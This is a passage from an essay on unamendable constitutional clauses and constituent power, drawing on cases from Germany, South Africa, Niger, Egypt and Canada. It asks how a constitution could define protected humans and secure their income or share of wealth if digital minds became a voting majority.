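The reply works only if the people can use the power that the clause reserves for them. Acar (2017), in *On Yaniv Roznai's Theory of Substantive Unamendability*, objects that amending a constitution is concrete and feasible, whereas no mechanism exists for invoking a power that by definition lies outside the law. In practice, politicians invoke it in the people's name. In 1999 Venezuela's Supreme Court allowed President Hugo Chávez to hold a referendum on a constituent assembly, although the 1961 constitution did not provide for one. Chávez's supporters won about 95% of the seats and replaced the constitution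 within the year.

Tushnet (2025), in *Amendment theory and constituent power*, points out that ordinary amendment procedures can also block changes that the people want. An unamendable clause removes any chance of making such changes by amendment. Suteu concludes that the tension with democracy persists even though a new constituent moment could in theory repeal the clause, and doubts that revolution is a real way out. According to Pozsár-Szentmiklósy's review of Suteu's 2021 book, eternity clauses may even protect a discriminatory status quo.

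Roznai's reply is logically sound, but it offers little to people who live under a bad clause. It also leaves a trade-off for anyone who wants to protect human entitlements, which are insecure if the people can easily use their reserved power. Making that power nearly impossible to use would make the entitlements safer, but it would also bring the clause close to the rule by the dead that Jefferson described.

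Madison answered Jefferson differently, writing that the dead leave improvements as well as laws, and that the living who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. Humans could make the same argument to digital minds, which would inherit human science and run in data centres that humans had built. The argument would justify some repayment, but debts are normally finite, so it is a poor case for a permanent share.

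### Whether delegation implies limits

Even if the amending power is delegated, it may not have unwritten limits. Stone (2018), in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments: Between Contradiction and Necessity*, argues that Roznai shows unamendability to be conceptually possible but not a necessary consequence of constitutionalism. A principal can give an agent narrow instructions or let the agent do whatever seems best.

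Sweden seems to have done the latter. Its parliament can amend or replace the constitution by passing the same text twice by simple majority, with a general election in between. No provision is unamendable. A court that applied Roznai's theory there would have to find a limit that the text contradicts. Humans should therefore not count on judges to infer protection from the nature of constitutions. They would need a text that clearly withholds the power.

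Acar doubts that anyone can identify the principal's instructions. The people who made a constitution die and others take their place, so after a generation it is hard to attribute the original intentions to the principal. Some constitutions also began as compromises, or as the work of foreign powers or coup leaders. In India it was unclear from the start whether the right to property was part of the constitution's identity, because the drafters had compromised between socialists and believers in a freer economy.

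Roznai holds that constituent power belongs to the people acting together, and so must be democratic. Acar thinks this argument is circular. A democratic founding requires rights that exist beforehand, such as free speech and an equal say in the process. If the founders violated those rights, some body would have to decide whether the result was ever a constitution, and any court with the authority to decide would get that authority from a constitution.

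### Germany's Article 146

Under Article 146, Germany's Basic Law will cease to apply on the day a constitution "freely adopted by the German people" takes effect. The drafters of 1949 regarded the Basic Law as provisional until East and West Germany reunited. State parliaments ratified it over Bavaria's objection, without a popular vote. In 1990 East Germany joined under the existing Basic Law, and parliament reworded Article 146 but kept it.

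German scholars disagree about whether a constitution adopted under Article 146 could abandon the principles that Article 79(3) protects. Some hold that it could, because Article 146 merely acknowledges a constitution-making power that no text can limit. Others reply that Article 146 is a procedure of the Basic Law, so anyone who relies on it must respect the Basic Law's core. They add that the article's present wording comes from an amendment, and that an amendment cannot create a way around the limits on amendments. A third group considers the article obsolete because its purpose was reunification.

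The Federal Constitutional Court has not settled whether the Basic Law's unamendable core would survive a new constitution. In 1951 it said that a constituent assembly is bound only by principles of justice that precede all written law. In its 2009 ruling on the Treaty of Lisbon, the court treated Article 146 as still in force but left open whether the commitment to dignity, freedom and equality binds even a people that replaces the Basic Law by lawful means.

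Humans would gain little protection even if the stricter view won. The new constitution would have to keep the principles of Articles 1 and 20, but these do not guarantee humans any particular share of land, wealth or votes. Article 146 sets no procedure, threshold or waiting period for adopting a new constitution. If the Bundestag had naturalised digital minds, they would belong to "the German people" and could vote for the new constitution. A simple majority might be enough to adopt it, whereas an ordinary amendment needs two thirds in both chambers.

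### A core that bound the next constitution

South Africa shows that an agreed core can survive the making of a new constitution. In 1993 the white minority government and its opponents adopted an interim constitution that listed 34 principles for the final one. An assembly chosen in 1994, in the first election open to all races, would write the final text, and a new Constitutional Court would check that it complied with the principles. In September 1996 the court refused to certify the assembly's draft, partly because it did not entrench the bill of rights firmly enough and gave the provinces too little power. The assembly revised the text, and the court certified it in December.

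A minority about to be outvoted had thus secured terms that the new majority's constitution had to meet. Humans would be in a similar position shortly before digital minds gained the vote. But the South African principles mostly protected rights that belonged to everyone. White voters got no permanent veto, and the minority parties' right to seats in the cabinet was due to end in 1999. After the constitution was certified, nobody could challenge it for violating the principles, and later amendments had to satisfy only the new text.

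The arrangement also depended on each party's share of voters staying fairly stable. The African National Congress won 252 of 400 seats in 1994, short of the two-thirds majority needed to adopt a constitution, so it had to bargain with other parties. A party whose voters could copy themselves might have reached two thirds before the assembly finished its work.

### What copying does to "the people"

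What follows is inference from the arguments of Roznai, Acar and Stone, who were not writing about digital minds. The theory depends on a people who can take back what they have delegated, but it does not say who belongs to that people. Acar notes that Roznai would need to choose between two models: the *ethnos*, a community united by descent or culture, and the *demos*, the citizens who govern themselves under common laws.

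If digital minds belong to the people, the reserved power passes to whoever can copy voters fastest. In the country of 100 million human voters, a digital bloc needs 200 million members to win an amendment by two thirds, but only slightly more than 100 million to win a referendum on a new constitution by simple majority. An unamendable clause would block the amendment but not the new constitution, which needs fewer votes. Acar asks whether such a referendum should require a larger majority, but that would only briefly delay a bloc that can double in size.

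Judges might also examine a digital bloc's amendments less strictly if the bloc used referendums. Roznai argues that the more directly an amending procedure involves the people, the closer it comes to the primary power and the more freedom it should have. Kenya's Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in 2022 when it trusted a referendum to protect the constitution's most important parts. Acar warns that governments can exploit this, citing Turkey, where voters narrowly approved a change from a parliamentary to a presidential system in April 2017. The risk is even greater where a company can create the voters.

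Humans could argue that a bloc made to order is not a people, and that its vote is no more an act of constituent power than a vote by one company's employees. This is reasonable, but it runs into Acar's circle. The old constitution's court could accept the argument, but the new constitution might abolish that court.

If digital minds do not belong to the people, humans keep the reserved power however many copies exist, but the reply to the dead hand objection works only for humans. Roznai can tell a human who dislikes the clause that the people remain free to replace it, but to a digital mind this would mean only that others are free to replace it. An enslaved South Carolinian in 1850 gained nothing from the power of the state's white voters to call a convention. Applied to digital minds, the theory would assume the exclusion it was supposed to justify.

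A constitution could avoid the choice by recognising two peoples. Bosnia's constitution calls Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs "constituent peoples", and a settlement could similarly treat humans and digital minds as joint founders, neither of whom could replace the constitution alone. This would extend the separate human vote from amendments to the making of a new constitution, and give digital minds a share in the power to change any provisions that burdened them. But if Sieyès was right that no promise binds a people that has changed its mind, the settlement would hold only as long as both sides gained from it or neither could enforce a different one. Humans would also have to offer it before digital minds could win a constituent referendum alone, because after that digital minds would have little reason to agree.

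### How long constitutions last

The fullest study of constitutional survival is *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. They recorded when more than 900 constitutional systems from 1789 to 2005 began and ended, and used event history analysis to estimate how a constitution's design and circumstances affect its yearly risk of replacement. They estimated that half of all constitutions end within about 19 years, the same period after which Jefferson thought constitutions should expire.

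If that risk stayed constant, about one constitution in 40 would last a century and one in 57,000 would last three centuries. Real risks vary a great deal, and the US constitution, for example, has been in force since 1789. Still, Bostrom and Shulman's suggested reserve of a tenth of all wealth would have to last far longer than constitutions normally do.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions tended to last longer when they were detailed, fairly easy to amend and written with the involvement of many groups. The finding about amendment suggests that unamendable provisions could shorten a constitution's life, because politicians have less reason to discard a constitution they can adapt. A clause that protects a few matters leaves most of this flexibility in place, but a long list of protected human shares in income, land and offices could make replacement the only way to change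 anything important.

No comparably clear estimate exists of whether unamendable clauses themselves lengthen or shorten a constitution's life. Simply comparing lifespans would mislead for at least two reasons. By Roznai's count, the clauses are most common in recent constitutions, which have had less time to fail. Drafters also use them where constitutions are fragile anyway. Suteu (2017), in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, describes how drafters use the clauses to make the terms of a political deal unamendable after a war or a dictatorship, and *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* argues that politicians and courts are most likely to misuse them in such places.

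Individual constitutions that limit amendment have varied widely in how long they lasted. The two oldest written national constitutions still in force, those of the United States and Norway (1814), both limit what amendments may do. John Locke's constitution for the colony of Carolina declared itself "sacred and unalterable" in 1669, but it was revised within a year, and the colony's owners had abandoned it by about 1700. Denmark's royal law of 1665, proclaimed for "everlasting time", lasted until 1849.

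### Two presidents and their term limits

Presidential term limits are an unusually good test of unamendable clauses, because the rule is a number and the person it restrains runs the state. Suteu lists term limits among the provisions that drafters often make unamendable.

Niger's 1999 constitution limited presidents to two five-year terms and forbade any revision of that rule. President Mamadou Tandja's second term was due to end in December 2009. Because the rule could not be amended, Tandja proposed a new constitution. On 25 May the Constitutional Court advised that this would be unlawful, and the next day Tandja dissolved parliament. In June the court annulled his decree calling a referendum, so Tandja dissolved the court and appointed another. On 4 August, according to the official result, more than 92% of voters approved a constitution that abolished the term limit and gave Tandja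 three more years without an election. The opposition had boycotted the vote and disputed the reported turnout.

Judges in Niger lost their posts after trying to enforce a protected term limit, unlike those in Honduras, who removed one themselves. West African governments suspended Niger from their regional organisation, and in February 2010 soldiers overthrew President Tandja, who had claimed to speak for the people. That October, voters approved another constitution, which made a two-term limit unamendable. President Mahamadou Issoufou obeyed the limit and stepped down in 2021, but soldiers seized power again in 2023.

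Egypt extended its president's time in office by amending its constitution rather than replacing it. The 2014 text allowed one re-election after a four-year term, and Article 226 barred amendments to the rules on re-election unless they brought "more guarantees". In April 2019, 531 of a possible 596 members of parliament approved a package that lengthened the term to six years, including the current term of President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi. Supporters argued that Article 226 protected the number of terms but not their length. The package also allowed Sisi to run once more. In a referendum held within a week, nearly 89% of those voting approved the changes, on a turnout of 44%. Sisi won again in 2023 and can now stay in office until 2030.

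A digital majority could remove a guaranteed human income by adopting a new constitution without it, as Tandja did with presidential term limits. Or it could copy Egypt's method by leaving the protected percentage unchanged but paying it every three years instead of every year.

EUCAnet's *Friends or Foes?* reports the argument that such clauses at least delay a takeover, give its opponents time to resist and warn the outside world. Niger's experience partly supports this. The clause gave the court grounds to object and forced Tandja to break the law openly, and ten weeks passed between the court's opinion and the referendum. In Egypt the clause caused no visible delay. EUCAnet also reports Suteu's reply that populists have been just as comfortable using unamendability as their opponents. In both Niger and Egypt, leaders did attack a clause. Presidents deterred by one would leave little trace,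 so these two cases cannot show how often the clauses work.

### Politics at computer speed

All this evidence comes from human electorates. The 19-year estimate is in calendar years, and nobody knows whether constitutions fail because years pass, because voters die and others replace them, or because governments meet a certain number of crises. These happen together in human societies, but with digital minds they could happen at different rates.

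If constitutions wear out through experience, fast minds would wear them out sooner. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human would experience 19 years in about a week. Such minds could spend a weekend debating a new constitution, which would feel to them like about five years, and vote on it before most humans had read the draft.

If the arrival of new voters matters most, the relevant measure is how fast digital voters can be copied. If the median forecasts in Caviola and Saad's survey are read as head counts, a constitution adopted when there were one million digital voters and 100 million human ones would have a majority of newer voters within about two years, compared with nearly 19 years in Jefferson's calculation. The founders would by then be a minority, but they would still be alive and drawing the income they had reserved for themselves, which might make newer voters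 angrier than if the founders had died.

The change could also make constitutions last longer. Minds that never die would have no generations in Jefferson's sense, and a population of copies that all wanted to keep an agreement might keep it longer than any human constitution has lasted. Two centuries of data don't show which outcome is more likely.

Drafters could still plan for the faster case by requiring that a new constitution take effect only after several calendar years and approval by a separate human majority. Anyone claiming constituent power could ignore the rule, as the French did in 1792. But banks, foreign governments and the old constitution's judges would have to decide which constitution to recognise, and the rule would give them a lawful reason to refuse one that the digital majority had written over a weekend.

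## How the protected humans and their entitlements would have to be defined

A rule can last indefinitely and still become worthless if its drafters chose its terms badly. In 1850 the Anishinaabe, an Indigenous people living around Lake Huron and Lake Superior, ceded their territories to the British Crown in return for a perpetual yearly payment. The treaties allowed the payment to rise, but any increase above £1 ($4) per person was at the Crown's discretion. The Crown raised the payment to $4 in 1875 and never raised it again.

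Nobody had repealed the treaty promise at issue in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), but neither Canada nor Ontario disputed that they had long been in breach of it. Justice Jamal, writing for a unanimous court, called what was left "an empty shell of a treaty promise", in a passage quoted in National Magazine's *Restoring the honour of the Crown after a breach of treaties*.

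A constitutional clause protecting humans would have to name a group and a benefit. A digital majority that could not amend the clause could still let inflation shrink the benefit, or enlarge the group until each member's share was negligible.

### Four definitions of a human

Drafters could define a human by species, by descent from a human parent, by a register closed on the day the constitution took effect, or by having a living biological body. No court is known to have applied such definitions to digital minds, so the results in this table are inferences.

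| Definition | Newborn | Uploaded person | That person's thousand copies | Heavily modified human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Protected | Probably excluded | Probably excluded | Unclear if the genes have changed a lot |
| Descent | Protected | Protected if the upload is the person who was born | Perhaps all protected | Protected |
| Closed register | Excluded | Protected if listed | One entry between them | Protected if listed |
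| Biological body | Protected | Excluded | Excluded | Protected until too little of the body is left |

Species is the simplest test for people alive today, but it becomes harder to apply if parents can edit their children's genes extensively. Biologists often define a species as a population whose members can breed with one another, which does not help a judge decide whether one unusual person is human. The test is also hard to apply to an uploaded mind, which has no cells or genes.

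A definition based on descent would include children no matter how much they had been modified, but it could also include too many digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman compare surviving as an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma. On that view, an uploaded person was born to human parents. But if that person were copied a thousand times, each copy could make the same argument, because each would remember the same childhood.

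A closed register cannot grow, so nobody could multiply the claimants, but it also leaves out every child born after the founding. The last people on it would die about a century later, unless medicine gave them the extreme longevity that Bostrom and Shulman think possible. They would then become a privileged class above their own grandchildren. The Cherokee Nation, which relies on rolls from the early twentieth century, avoids excluding later generations by admitting descendants of the people listed. But officials had put people whom Cherokees once enslaved on a separate roll, and the descendants of those people were still fighting for citizenship in court in 2017.

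A biological body is the best test of need, since bodies require food and shelter. But this test would end an uploaded citizen's entitlements on the day of the upload, and it sets no obvious point at which someone who gradually replaces their brain with hardware would lose theirs.

The definition of a protected human could differ between entitlements. A subsistence income could go to everyone with a biological body. If an upload cost almost nothing to run, it would lose little by being left out. A share of wealth could be tied to a recorded human birth, like the separate human vote, and an upload's copies would divide one share between them.

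### How German judges settled the edge of human life

In the NPD judgment, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court based dignity on belonging to the human race, but it did not have to decide who belongs. It had already faced part of that question in two abortion cases.

In 1974, parliament removed the punishment for abortions that a doctor performed in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy with the woman's consent. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 25 February 1975* (1975) annulled this rule insofar as it exempted abortions without a recognised justification. The court held that the constitution's right to life, which belongs to "every person", covers the unborn.

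The constitution's drafters had left the point unclear. In 1949 a small party proposed adding a sentence to protect "germinating life", and the main committee rejected it 11 to 7. One member stated for the record that the right to life did not cover the unborn, but the committee's written report said that most members had voted no because they thought the text already covered the unborn. Twenty-six years later, the judges relied partly on that report. If drafters cannot agree about uploads and leave "human" undefined, they would leave the same kind of choice to a future court.

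The judges reasoned that human development is continuous, with no sharp turning point even at birth, so they refused to start protection at a later stage. They also held that a human need not be aware of their dignity to have it, and that the potential present from the beginning is enough. Someone whose brain cells were replaced with chips over thirty years would also change without a sharp turning point. German judges might therefore protect that person throughout, and would struggle to explain why protection should end when the last cell is replaced.

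The argument from potential could also favor digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman note that, on some theories, a human baby has a higher moral status because of what it can become. On those theories, an AI that would become extremely capable if someone removed a safety limit might also have a strong claim to higher status.

Other parts of the rulings favour a narrower reading. The 1975 judges were certain that individual life exists from the fourteenth day after conception, which they associated with implantation and "individuation". An embryo can no longer split into twins after about that time, but a digital mind can do so at any time. The Federal Constitutional Court (1993) described the unborn as an individual life with a "genetically determined identity", unique and unmistakable. A thousand identical copies of a digital mind would not fit that description, although German law protects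 both of a pair of identical twins, who share their genes.

The 1993 ruling also treated who is protected and how they are protected as separate questions. Abortion remained unlawful in principle, but parliament could leave it unpunished in the first twelve weeks if the woman had received counselling. The judges accepted that working with the woman might protect unborn life better than threatening her. They required only that the protection as a whole be effective, a rule they called the "prohibition on too little protection". A court could likewise agree that a human clause covers someone and still give parliament wide discretion over what that person receives.

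### Fixed sums, standards and lists of goods

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, preserves the right to a jury in common-law suits "where the value in controversy shall exceed twenty dollars" (Constitution Annotated, 2022). Twenty dollars in 1800 had the buying power of about $359 in 2023, so this fixed threshold has lost about 94% of its value. It now excludes almost no suits, since filing a civil suit in federal court costs about $400.

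Hamburger (2025), in *The Value of Jury Rights*, denies that this was a blunder. English common-law courts had heard claims above forty shillings, and Hamburger argues that the twenty dollars likewise marked the lower limit of common-law jurisdiction, and that the drafters wanted juries to be available in almost all civil cases. By contrast, a 2005 *Harvard Law Review* note that Hamburger cites concludes that the clause can no longer serve its original purpose, though it accepts that the drafters knew about inflation.

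On either view, inflation widened the right, because the sum was a threshold that claimants had to meet. In the Canadian treaties the sum was the benefit, so inflation made it nearly worthless. A clause that promised every human $20,000 a year would lose its value in the same way.

Drafters could tie the sum to prices. Virginia did something similar in 1780, when its paper money was collapsing, by letting a single justice of the peace decide only cases worth no more than 200 pounds of tobacco. That worked while Virginians used tobacco much like money, but tobacco would be a strange measure now.

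A guaranteed standard of living adjusts to prices without an index. The mildest minimum Bostrom and Shulman suggest for humanity is such a standard, under which everyone would have access to "at least a fantastically good life". But somebody has to decide what the standard includes, and judges can check calories and floor space far more easily than whether a life is fantastically good.

The body that pays an entitlement should not also decide its amount. The Canadian trial judge read the treaties as promising the Anishinaabe a fair share of the revenue from their land, but a majority of the appeal court rejected that reading. The Supreme Court left the amount to the Crown's discretion, and required the Crown to exercise that discretion liberally and justly and to increase the payments for past years. Yet Justice Jamal wrote, in a passage Bankes quotes, that the Crown had "lost the moral authority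 to simply say 'trust us'". The Lake Superior group, which filed its claim in 2001, waited 23 years for this ruling.

The clause could instead list particular goods, such as a home, clean water and a fixed amount of electricity. The state would have to deliver them whatever they cost, and a court could easily check whether it had. But lists go out of date. In 2130, a right to the medicines of 2030 would not cover the better treatments developed since.

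### The split of 99.99% and 0.01%

A share of total wealth grows with the economy and needs no list. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide all resources between humans and super-beneficiaries, the digital minds that benefit more from resources than humans do:

- **A:** humans receive 100%.
- **B:** super-beneficiaries receive 100%.
- **C:** super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% and humans receive 0.01%.

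They estimate that each side gets more than nine tenths of what it wants under C. If the two sides fought instead, with an even chance of ending in A or B, each would get about half on average, even if the fight itself caused no losses.

The amount humans receive under that estimate depends on growth. If the economy becomes *g* times as large, a share *s* of it equals *s* × *g* times today's total. A 0.01% share would therefore equal everything the world produces today once the economy is 10,000 times as large.

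World output is now roughly $14,000 a year per person. The table treats the share as a share of output and assumes that the human population and the prices humans face stay the same. It compares C with a 10% reserve, Bostrom and Shulman's most generous suggestion.

| Growth of the economy | Yearly income per human from 0.01% | Yearly income per human from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | $140 | $140,000 |
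| 1,000-fold | $1,400 | $1.4 million |
| 10,000-fold | $14,000 | $14 million |
| 1,000,000-fold | $1.4 million | $1.4 billion |

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest giving each person at least one quadrillionth of all resources in the accessible universe. For eight billion people, that adds up to 0.0008% of the total, about a twelfth of what C gives them. Each share might still amount to many thousands of stars, but distant stars couldn't help feed anyone until someone could reach and use them.

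### When a share fails

A share of 0.01% would be disastrous if growth were modest. After 100-fold growth, it would pay each human 38 cents a day. The economy would take about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold at 3% a year, or a little over 13 years if it doubled annually. Even during those 13 years, humans would need something else to live on.

Prices and population matter as well. If the number of human claimants becomes *n* times as large, and the things humans need become *p* times as expensive relative to everything else, each human's income in today's terms is

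$14,000 × *s* × *g* / (*n* × *p*).

With *s* at 0.01% and 10,000-fold growth, the yearly income would fall from $14,000 to $1,400, less than $4 a day, if the number of claimants doubled and the relative price of human necessities rose fivefold.

Such a price rise is plausible because digital minds would compete with humans for land and energy. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. A human who wanted that energy would have to outbid minds that could get a combined 120 months of life from it. Cheap software and entertainment might lower average prices even as food became unaffordable, so the problem would not show up in an average price index.

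If each copy of an uploaded person counted as a human, one person could make eight billion copies, which would collect half of an equally divided fund and halve everyone else's payment. Dividing one person's share among all the copies would prevent this. If each person's share were fixed instead of the total, the total would grow with the population, and a quadrillion people with a quadrillionth each would own everything, leaving nothing for anyone else.

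The payer can also shrink a share by choosing how to define the total. The film *Coming to America* earned hundreds of millions of dollars after its release in 1988, but Paramount's accounts showed no net profit. A writer with a contractual share of net profits was therefore owed nothing until a court rejected the formula. A digital government could leave computing power or assets in space out of "total wealth". Humans would need independent auditors and a definition that covered assets not yet invented.

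A combination would be safer than any single form. The clause could guarantee each human either a basket of necessities or an equal portion of a fixed share, whichever was worth more. The basket would protect humans if growth was low or necessities became expensive, and the share would let them benefit from a boom. If necessities cost $14,000 a year per person, the basket would take half of an economy twice the size of today's, but only 1% of one a hundred times the size of today's. It would therefore burden digital minds heavily only in the early years.

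### A narrow core or a broad one

A narrow, precise clause is easier to enforce. In 1785 New Hampshire's legislature let officials decide claims of up to ten pounds without a jury. According to Hamburger, the state's courts repeatedly held this unconstitutional the next year because the traditional limit was forty shillings, or two pounds. The violation was clear from the amounts alone. A judge could enforce a right to 2,500 calories a day just as easily, even against a hostile government.

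Precise definitions work less well when circumstances change. Alexander Hamilton opposed a constitutional guarantee of civil juries because nobody could say in advance where the right should stop, and he preferred to leave the matter to legislators. James Madison had agreed, but he proposed the guarantee in 1789 to reassure the public that its liberties would last. Humans writing a clause about digital minds would be even less able than Hamilton to foresee the cases it would have to cover.

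A broad clause, such as "humans shall have the means to flourish", could cover threats that no drafter imagined, but it would also let judges reach almost any result. Judges friendly to humans might protect all human property, including computers that ran conscious minds, while hostile judges might decide that a human in a comfortable simulation was flourishing. The broad clause also carries a greater risk of injustice to digital minds than a basket of necessities does, because no one can say how much it might take from them, whereas the basket takes a known and probably shrinking part of the economy.

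Narrowness is more dangerous in the definition of the group, because it can exclude people the drafters never considered, such as a child with an artificial genome and no genetic parents. One remedy is to let ordinary law add people to the protected group but never remove them. This works for necessities, since feeding a newcomer need not take food from anyone else. If the group is entitled to a fixed share of wealth, however, every addition reduces what the others receive. A digital majority could then make the clause worthless by declaring ten billion digital minds human. Additions to that group would need the consent of its existing members, who would lose money each time they agreed.
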